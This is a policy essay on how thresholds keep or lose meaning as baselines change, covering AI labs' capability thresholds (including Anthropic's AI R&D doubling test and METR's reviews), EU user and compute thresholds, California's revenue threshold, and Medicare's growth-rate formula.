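*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version of its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it still linked to the April 2025 update of the rules.

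A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This involves no comparison with unaided people, but part of the standard can still change. If defenders use AI to repair their software, a system that counts as well protected in 2028 will be harder to break into than one in 2026, and a model that met the threshold in 2026 might no longer meet it.

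Thresholds of this kind can also miss a danger that a comparison would reveal. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks. A model might make human hackers far more effective long before it can do their work alone.

Google's baseline is a world without generative AI rather than a particular year. People in that world would still have current textbooks, laboratory equipment and prices, so this baseline separates the effects of AI from other causes better than a fixed year does. But nobody can observe such a world, and it becomes harder to imagine as AI spreads.

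The phrase "historical rates" is more open to interpretation. If progress doubles from 10 points a year to 20 and stays there, it is at first twice the historical rate, but after enough years 20 points becomes the historical rate.

Anthropic's baseline year, 2023, is later than OpenAI's, and its baseline includes GPT-4, so the same model would show a smaller gain against it. But OpenAI's threshold is about novices, while Anthropic's is about whether a well-funded team could manage without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic uses a separate threshold, the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, and names no baseline year for it.

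### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which both of these conditions must hold:

current pace ≥ 2 × pace expected without significant help from AI

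current pace ≥ 2 × fastest sustained pace observed without significant help from AI

"Sustained" means lasting at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A doubled pace means two baseline years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is 81-fold progress in a year, not 18-fold.

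If progress becomes harder, the first condition can be met without the second. Suppose the fastest sustained pace in the past was 15 points a year on some index of capabilities. The easy improvements run out, and Anthropic would manage only 8 points a year without AI but manages 16 with it. AI has doubled the pace, which meets the first condition, but 16 is far below the 30 points that the second requires.

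Anthropic revised the wording in July 2026 to deal with this case. It would not consider the threshold crossed if AI merely offset a slowdown, because the threshold is meant to detect AI that improves itself faster and faster. This suits that purpose, but it means a company could owe half its progress to AI without crossing the threshold. Anthropic had already revised the definition once that year, in April, to clarify its language about doubling after readers pointed out that it was unclear.

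METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the interval includes 2, the scores alone don't establish whether the pace had doubled.

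There was a similar dispute about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the full investigation and thought the threshold had already been crossed. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, as with the time horizon one minute short of 12 hours.

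The result also depends on which years count as free of significant help from AI. Progress had already sped up in 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident that AI was not the cause. If that is right, the faster pace of 2025 belongs in the baseline, but if AI did cause some of the speedup, including it makes the baseline too high and the test understates the acceleration. For example, if progress without AI is 10 points a year but was 12 in the baseline year with AI's help, a current pace of 20 would count as a 1.67-fold acceleration instead of a twofold one.

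On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Zinner sees a good reason for the rule, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it, so safeguards triggered by the scores may come too late.

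Outsiders cannot check an expectation as easily as a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk, to avoid helping other developers. The filing doesn't name the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

### When an old comparison stops being useful

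In the five-release example, the dated comparison seems clearly better, because it shows that the danger has grown. But it may trigger safeguards that no longer reduce the danger.

Suppose that just before the third release, another company publishes a model that anyone can download and run without safeguards, and 31% of beginners succeed with it. The developer's third release would raise this to 32%, which is 12 points above the original 20%, so the release triggers safeguards. But even perfect safeguards would prevent only 1 point of that increase, because beginners refused by the new model can use the other company's. The safeguards would also turn away some students and researchers with legitimate questions.

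This is a strong argument about which safeguards to choose, but it doesn't show that the threshold should move. If 31% of beginners can already complete the task, governments and laboratories need to know that, whichever model the beginners used. Some measures remain useful even when a rival's model is just as capable. At its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to an attack early. Better detection would help no matter which company's model an attacker used.

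The tools of 2021 are also hard to recreate in practice. The web now contains a lot of text written by AI, and search engines often show an AI answer above the links. The people in a test may also have learned from chatbots for years, and they can't set that knowledge aside. A developer could use results from 2021, but only if someone gave the same task to similar people that year. In most cases, the developer has to estimate what such people would have achieved, and the estimate becomes less reliable as time passes.

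### Comparison groups that no longer work without AI

A recent biology trial shows how hard it is to measure a gain even against a comparison group from the same year. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus.

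Of those with language models, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the central steps, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) of those with the internet only. One more success in the language-model group would have made the two rates almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6, so a gain of 10 points, as in the invented threshold, seems unlikely. But the models could have nearly doubled the success rate, and a trial of this size might well have failed to detect it.

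The results on individual tasks give some reason to suspect a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about what a beginner could do with those of late 2026.

Anyone who repeats the trial will have to decide what "internet only" means now that search results include answers written by AI. If the researchers leave those answers in, they learn what a chatbot adds to an ordinary search, but the comparison group improves whenever the search engine does. A later trial could then find the same gain as an earlier one even though the success rate had risen in both groups. If the researchers block the answers, the results are easier to compare with older trials, but the comparison group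 searches in a way that hardly anyone else still does.

METR had a related problem finding software developers who were willing to work without AI. In a study published in 2025, it found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. When it ran a larger study later that year, some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR reported in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of those who did take part had held back some tasks for the same reason.

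The people and tasks that gain most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. The new results suggested that AI now saved time, but METR considered them too unreliable to show how much and decided to redesign the experiment. Paying participants more might persuade some of them to work without AI, but it wouldn't restore the habits they had before.

The same problem affects thresholds for AI research. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had to imagine working without AI, and people who haven't done so for a year may misjudge how productive they would be. Even if their estimate is right, it is not comparable with METR's 1.9, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish.

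Self-driving cars raise a similar question, in a field with much better records. To judge whether they are safer than human drivers, researchers compare crashes per mile, but the human rate varies greatly by place and time. Robotaxis do much of their driving in busy city districts, while the human average for a whole county also includes quiet suburbs.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen et al., 2024) adjusted the human crash rate to match where Waymo's driverless taxis had driven, over a total of more than 20 million miles. In San Francisco, this raised the human rate by between 10% and 47%, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. Adjusting for the time of day, which the data allowed only in San Francisco, changed the rate by between −2% and +16%.

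Such adjustments can affect the comparison as much as the cars' own record does. If human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 1.5, the driverless cars crash 25% less often. If the human rate on the same streets is actually 2.8, they crash 46% less often. The researchers worked for Waymo, which benefits from a higher human rate, but matching the streets is fairer than comparing city traffic with suburban traffic.

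The human rate also changes over the years as more ordinary cars get automatic brakes and other safety features. The current rate is the right comparison for someone choosing between a robotaxi and a modern car, but someone who wants to know whether roads have become safer since 2020 needs the 2020 rate. Similarly, comparing an AI model with a moving baseline helps a developer judge what one more release would add, while comparing it with a baseline from a fixed date shows how much the danger has grown.

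### What if a competitor has fewer safeguards?

Some frameworks consider other companies' models when deciding on safeguards, even where the threshold itself has a fixed comparison. Google's tests for misuse compare a model with a world without generative AI. But once a model has reached a threshold, Google may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, because releasing its own would then probably add little risk. In the five-release example, the third release would cross the threshold, but Google might accept lighter safeguards because of the rival's model.

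OpenAI added a clause of this kind in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

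Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy makes any promise to delay depend on Anthropic's competitors. The table covers models that have crossed, or are about to cross, the threshold for automated AI research.

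| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
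| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one such competitor has weak safety measures | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last situation is probably the most likely, and it is where the old promise would have mattered most. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Google similarly argues that expensive security measures protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

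That argument is convincing when a rival's model has no working safeguards at all. It is weaker when several companies have imperfect ones. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each company's safeguards. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting past at least one. The fifth company adds 6.6 percentage points, which is less than the first company's 10 but still substantial. If the fifth company weakens its safeguards on the grounds that dangerous models are already available, it makes the attacker more likely to succeed.

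The clauses also weaken the pressure on every company, because each can truthfully say that its release adds little to what others already offer, just as each of the five releases in the example added only 4 points to its predecessor. If every company relies on this argument, none is responsible for the total increase. Anthropic has tried to limit the problem by saying it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies. Its board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

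Another difficulty is that companies know little about one another's safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in 2026, at some competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Companies can evidently stop for a while without a promise from their competitors. But a delay of a few weeks hurts a company much less than an open-ended one, so these pauses don't show that a company would keep the old kind of promise.

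OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind. The standards would limit how far AI systems may exceed human capabilities, and the limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as human capabilities develop. This comparison also moves, and if "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI, every better model would raise the limit for the next one.

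OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the limit with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

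## Do legal thresholds for AI keep their meaning as users and computing power grow?

Company thresholds are hard to apply because someone has to estimate what people could do without a given AI model. Lawmakers mostly avoid this problem by using quantities that a company can look up in its records: how many people use a service, how many calculations went into training a model, or how much money the developer earns. The main weakness of such thresholds, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, is that most risks increase gradually while a threshold divides companies into two groups.

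User numbers, computing power and revenue have all grown quickly in AI. A European threshold for users adjusts to population size, but the main thresholds for computing power and revenue stay the same until someone changes them.

### 45 million users

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines. At least once a year, they must assess how their services might spread illegal content, harm children or affect elections, and take measures to reduce those risks. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population.

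Article 33 indexes this threshold to the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must adjust it once the population has changed by at least 5% since 2020, or since the last adjustment:

new threshold = 10% × current population, rounded to a whole number of millions

The 5% condition means that the threshold doesn't change every time statisticians publish new population figures. In a union of roughly 450 million people, 5% is about 22 million. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review the law required, found that the population had grown by only 2.7 million since 2020, or 0.6%. At that pace, the first adjustment would be about 40 years away. It could come sooner if a large country joined or left. Britain's departure in 2020, for example, cut the population by about 13%.

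A 5% increase would raise the threshold to only 47 million, but that could matter to a service close to it. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that the games platform Roblox has 46.6 million users. Roblox would fall just short of the new threshold, and the Commission would have to release it from the extra duties if it stayed below for a full year.

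### ChatGPT crosses the threshold

The number of people who use a service can change much faster than the population. Every six months, OpenAI has to publish the average number of monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. The first two figures in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Williams and Meijer's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*, the fourth from Search Engine Journal, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

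| Six months to | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. They have four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

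By then, eleven months had passed since the end of the first period in which ChatGPT was above the threshold. The marketplace Shein got its designation two months after it reported 108 million users. The difference seems to arise because the extra duties apply to platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that writes its own answers doesn't clearly belong to either group. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman told Williams and Meijer that language models might fall under the law, depending on a case-by-case analysis. The Commission eventually decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

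### Should the threshold follow use?

If the threshold had been tied to the use of online services instead of the population, it would have risen as more people used more services. That would have kept the number of designated services low but defeated the purpose of the law. The extra duties exist because a service that reaches a tenth of the population can affect society as a whole, and growth in other services does not reduce that reach. The threshold therefore works as lawmakers intended when use grows and more services pass 45 million.

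The number of monthly users is a crude measure of influence. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts as much as someone who talks to it for hours every day. If every user spent twice as long on a service, its influence would probably grow while its user count stayed the same. The threshold also doesn't distinguish between services above it, so ChatGPT and Roblox are both "very large" although one has about four times as many users as the other. The law partly accounts for this difference by requiring each service to take measures in proportion to its own risks.

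In its 2025 review, the European Commission called the threshold of 45 million users "well calibrated" to capture services that may cause harm across society. It mainly cited the variety of designated services, from social media to app stores, and the fact that fast-growing marketplaces had come under the extra duties soon after they started. By then it had designated 25 services, more than planners had expected, and had withdrawn one designation. This shows that the threshold captures large services. But the Commission did not compare them with smaller services, such as those with 30 million users, so the review offers little evidence that 45 million is better than another number. The Commission was less sure about the legal categories and said it might have to revisit them by November 2027 because of generative AI.

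The Digital Markets Act, a related law, also uses a threshold of 45 million users, but its purpose is to keep markets open to competitors. It applies to companies that control access to many customers. A company is presumed to have this power if, among other conditions, one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the company has yearly EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. The Commission can update the method for counting users, but under recital 22 of the law, its delegated acts (rules it adopts under powers that a law gives it) should not amend the thresholds themselves. If the population grew by 5%, the Digital Services Act's threshold would rise to 47 million, while the Digital Markets Act's would stay at 45 million until lawmakers amended it.

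The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change while the number stays the same. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The 45-million-user threshold therefore also determines who supervises some AI systems, a purpose it did not have in 2022.

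### Counting calculations

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one such calculation. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25.

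Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its developer then has additional duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if it is equally capable.

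The Commission can also amend the threshold, and must do so when necessary, so that it reflects the state of the art. It had not done so by late November 2026, when the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gave 10^25. The July 2026 amendments postponed many other parts of the law but did not change the threshold.

California's September 2025 law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times that of the EU's AI Act. The count includes any later training of the same model. From 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The 10^26 figure first appeared in an executive order by President Biden and later in his administration's export rules, but the Trump administration abandoned both.

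### How many models will cross?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed these thresholds. They estimated that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two sources' figures, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the first given three times the weight of the second. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028.

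Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of it, and those in the next size class down used about 9%. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year.

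| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |

In this forecast, if the threshold is ten times higher, the number of models above it reaches the same level about two years later. Almost the same number of models are above 10^26 at the end of 2026 as were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the count above 10^26 in 2028 similarly matches the count above 10^25 in 2026. If the Commission adopted California's threshold of 10^26, it would have about two years before it had to deal with as many models again.

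The forecast for 10^25 was close at first: it gives 23 models above that threshold for the end of 2024, and the research organisation Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more were expected to pass 10^25 within months, which is roughly what the forecast implies.

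Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell inside its 90% intervals. This check is limited because they had used data from the same years to build the method, and because some intervals were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128.

The number of models above 10^25 also differs from the number that the AI Act regulates. Some models are available only in China, some came out before the duties began in August 2025, and image generators may not count as general-purpose models. But companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own. The data include only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

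### A threshold relative to the largest model

A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Comparing these yearly figures with the 165 models is misleading, because 165 is a cumulative total since the first model crossed 10^25. The next table puts all three on a yearly basis. Its first two rows are approximate because they are differences between the medians above.

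| New models in the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

A simple example shows why the last row hardly changes. Suppose developers spend 10^27 FLOP on training in one year and the largest model takes a fifth of it, 2 × 10^26. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the total, or 9 × 10^26. If they average 7.5 × 10^25 each, there are 12 of them, and only a few exceed 10^26. Now let everything grow fourfold:

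(4 × 9 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 7.5 × 10^25) = 12

There are still 12 models, but nearly all of them exceed 10^26.

The projected number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays steady mostly because Kumar and Manning assumed the same range for the largest model's share in every future year. The historical number varied more, with 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. It was still much more stable than the number of models above 10^24 FLOP, which rose from 0 to 19 over the same years.

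A relative threshold also makes a company's duties depend on its competitors. If one developer trained a model twenty times larger than anyone else's, every other new model would fall outside the rules, however capable it was. In the calculation for 2024, the largest model was slightly smaller than that of the year before, so the relative threshold would have caught 31 models, about twice as many as in the later forecasts. A company might not know whether it was covered, because developers often keep the size of their training runs secret. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference model for three months at a time, which would help companies plan but would still require the regulator to know which model is the largest.

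### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because computing power becomes cheaper and developers spend more on it. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. The same number of chips running four times as fast would take about a week. More companies can then afford to cross the threshold, including some whose models are well behind the best.

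Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same capabilities from fewer calculations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the lowest estimate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP needs only about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later:

10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

At the highest estimate, it would need less than 3 × 10^21, although such fast progress may not last two years. In both cases, a model as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind could be well below the threshold.

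The two trends call for opposite corrections. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to about 10^26 to keep the number of regulated models the same for two years, but lower it to about 10^24 or less to keep covering the same level of capability. Researchers disagree about which matters more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a threshold meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few of the most advanced systems. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

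Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The newest and largest models may have abilities that nobody has seen before, so a regulator looking for unknown dangers should concentrate on them and let the threshold rise. If the danger is a specific ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, that ability doesn't become safer when better models appear, and the threshold should fall. The AI Act is closer to the first purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that moves as models improve. Some companies have used similar moving comparisons for their own thresholds.

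Lowering the threshold can work only for a while. *The Closing Window* warns that governance based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, a threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover many harmless ones.

### Compute that the thresholds leave out

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce a hundred answers and choose the best. Both methods use computing power at inference, when the model is working on a user's request. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal regimes and finds that their thresholds count only training compute, so a model just below 10^25 stays below the threshold however long it reasons.

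Adapting an existing model causes a similar problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the additional training typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could gain a dangerous specialist skill with less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP of extra training and remain at about half the EU threshold. The same paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

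Her criticism is strongest against a law that uses compute as its only test. It is weaker against the AI Act, which lets the Commission designate smaller models too. But the Commission must first learn that such a model exists and get evidence of what it can do, and a compute threshold was meant to spare regulators that work.

### Thresholds in money

California reserves its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Legislation in Illinois uses the same revenue threshold. The aim is to spare small companies and universities the paperwork.

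California's $500 million revenue threshold is not indexed to inflation, so it becomes stricter over time, as does the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. With inflation of 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. For AI companies, however, growth matters much more than inflation. A company whose revenue starts at $100 million and doubles every year passes $500 million in less than two and a half years.

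Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it shows little about how dangerous its models are. A new company might train a very capable model with investors' money before it has many customers. It would then be exempt from the strictest duties until the year after its revenue passed the threshold, even if its model was as risky as its larger competitors' models.

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a threshold based on training cost rises in terms of compute as computing gets cheaper, without anyone changing the law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a cost threshold of $100 million, adjusted for inflation every year. If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, $100 million buys 10^26. If the price of computing then halves, the same money buys 2 × 10^26. A cost threshold therefore catches fewer of the models that have merely become cheap to train, but a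 dangerous model that costs less to train each year also drops below it sooner.

### The case for keeping a fixed number

A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before it starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. It then knows its duties in advance, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute thresholds are useful because they are objective and let governments act early, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a model to test and may miss some risks. The paper nevertheless expects any fixed threshold to become outdated soon.

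Supporters also argue that a compute threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A filter can tolerate some errors if the next step takes little effort and someone corrects the mistakes. If a harmless model above the threshold needs only a short review, including too many such models does little damage. But if crossing the threshold triggers the full set of duties, as it does under the EU's presumption unless the developer successfully contests it, every unnecessary case takes up the time of both the company and the AI Office. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could make the duties lighter for less risky models and hire more staff, or exclude some models altogether.

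These remedies deal only with models that the filter catches unnecessarily. A dangerous model that the filter misses gets no review unless someone notices it another way, so a threshold that is somewhat too low seems better than one that is too high, as long as the first review stays short.

Experts and several governments had urged the European Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi. Companies that have planned around the threshold have a reasonable interest in keeping it, but it dates from 2023, when only four notable models exceeded it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 such models by the end of 2026.

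## Which rules keep a target meaningful when its baseline changes?

The EU's threshold for user numbers adjusts automatically with population, but its threshold for computing power stays the same until the Commission changes it. Officials and companies have tried five main rules for keeping a number meaningful: state it as a share or rate, index it, recalculate it after defined changes, deliberately freeze its baseline, or set a date or event that triggers a review. Each works in some cases and has failed badly in others.

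### State a share or a rate

A rate adjusts to growth automatically, and its main weakness is that it can therefore fall while the total rises. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that the company's greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue fell 18%, from 91.3 tonnes in fiscal year 2020 to 75.0 tonnes in fiscal year 2025. Revenue nearly doubled over the same period, so total emissions rose by 62%.

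The result also depends on what the emissions are divided by. Revenue rises with inflation, so if Microsoft raised all its prices by 10% and sold just as much, its emissions per dollar would fall by 9% with no benefit to the climate. Microsoft's actual electricity use per dollar of revenue rose by about three quarters. Microsoft publishes these ratios, but its climate target limits total emissions.

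### Index the number

Indexing works well for the EU's user threshold, which moves only after the population has changed by 5%. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, had much more trouble with its Sustainable Growth Rate formula.

Congress adopted a formula in 1997 to control Medicare spending on doctors' services. The formula set a spending target that grew each year with doctors' costs, the number of patients, economic growth per person and changes in the law. Unlike the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, the target followed both prices and population. If spending exceeded the target, Medicare had to lower the fees it paid doctors.

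The formula was cumulative: it counted all the excess spending since 1996, not just last year's. In simplified form, it adjusted the next year's fees by

0.75 × (target − spending) ÷ spending + 0.33 × (total target so far − total spending so far) ÷ spending

Suppose the target is $100 billion a year and spending is $105 billion. If Congress cancels the cut each time and nothing else changes, the formula gives:

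| After year | Total excess so far | Adjustment to fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | −5.1% |
| 2 | $10 billion | −6.7% |
| 3 | $15 billion | −8.3%, limited by law to −7% |

Doctors exceed the yearly target by no more in the third year than in the first, but the cut grows because the excess from earlier years still counts. Medicare then added an allowance for the rise in doctors' costs, so a 7% reduction usually lowered fees by about 5%.

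The way Congress postponed the cuts made them grow faster still. For 2007 the formula required a cut of 5.0%. Congress froze fees instead, but only for that year, and told Medicare to calculate the fees for 2008 as if the freeze had never happened. The formula then required another cut of 5.3%, starting from the level that fees would have reached after the first one:

0.950 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90

Doctors now faced a cut of about 10%. Congress kept postponing it, and the scheduled cut grew to about 21% for 2010 and 27.4% for 2012. It then shrank because spending grew more slowly, but it was still 21.2% in April 2015.

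Medicare made only one lasting cut under the formula, of about 5% in 2002. From 2003 to 2014, Congress passed 17 laws to prevent further cuts. Most members wanted to abolish the formula, but official budget forecasts included the cuts, so repeal appeared to cost far more than another short postponement. When spending slowed, the estimated ten-year cost of keeping fees level fell from about $245 billion in 2012 to $138 billion in early 2013. That made repeal easier, and Congress passed it by large majorities in April 2015.

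The formula also gave individual doctors no reason to provide fewer services. If one doctor ordered fewer tests, the national total hardly changed, and her fees still fell with everyone else's. She could protect her income from a fee cut by ordering more.

Only one of the 17 interventions corrected a mistake. Medicare had underestimated patient numbers and economic growth for 1998 and 1999, which made the target too low in every later year, and the law didn't let officials fix it. In February 2003 Congress allowed them to, and fees rose by 1.6% instead of falling by 4.4%. Correcting the error was a sound reason to move the target. The later interventions postponed the resulting fee cuts without changing the target.

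Congress replaced the formula with small fee increases written into the law, followed by several years with none. This schedule was not tied to inflation, so doctors soon complained that their fees were falling behind their costs.

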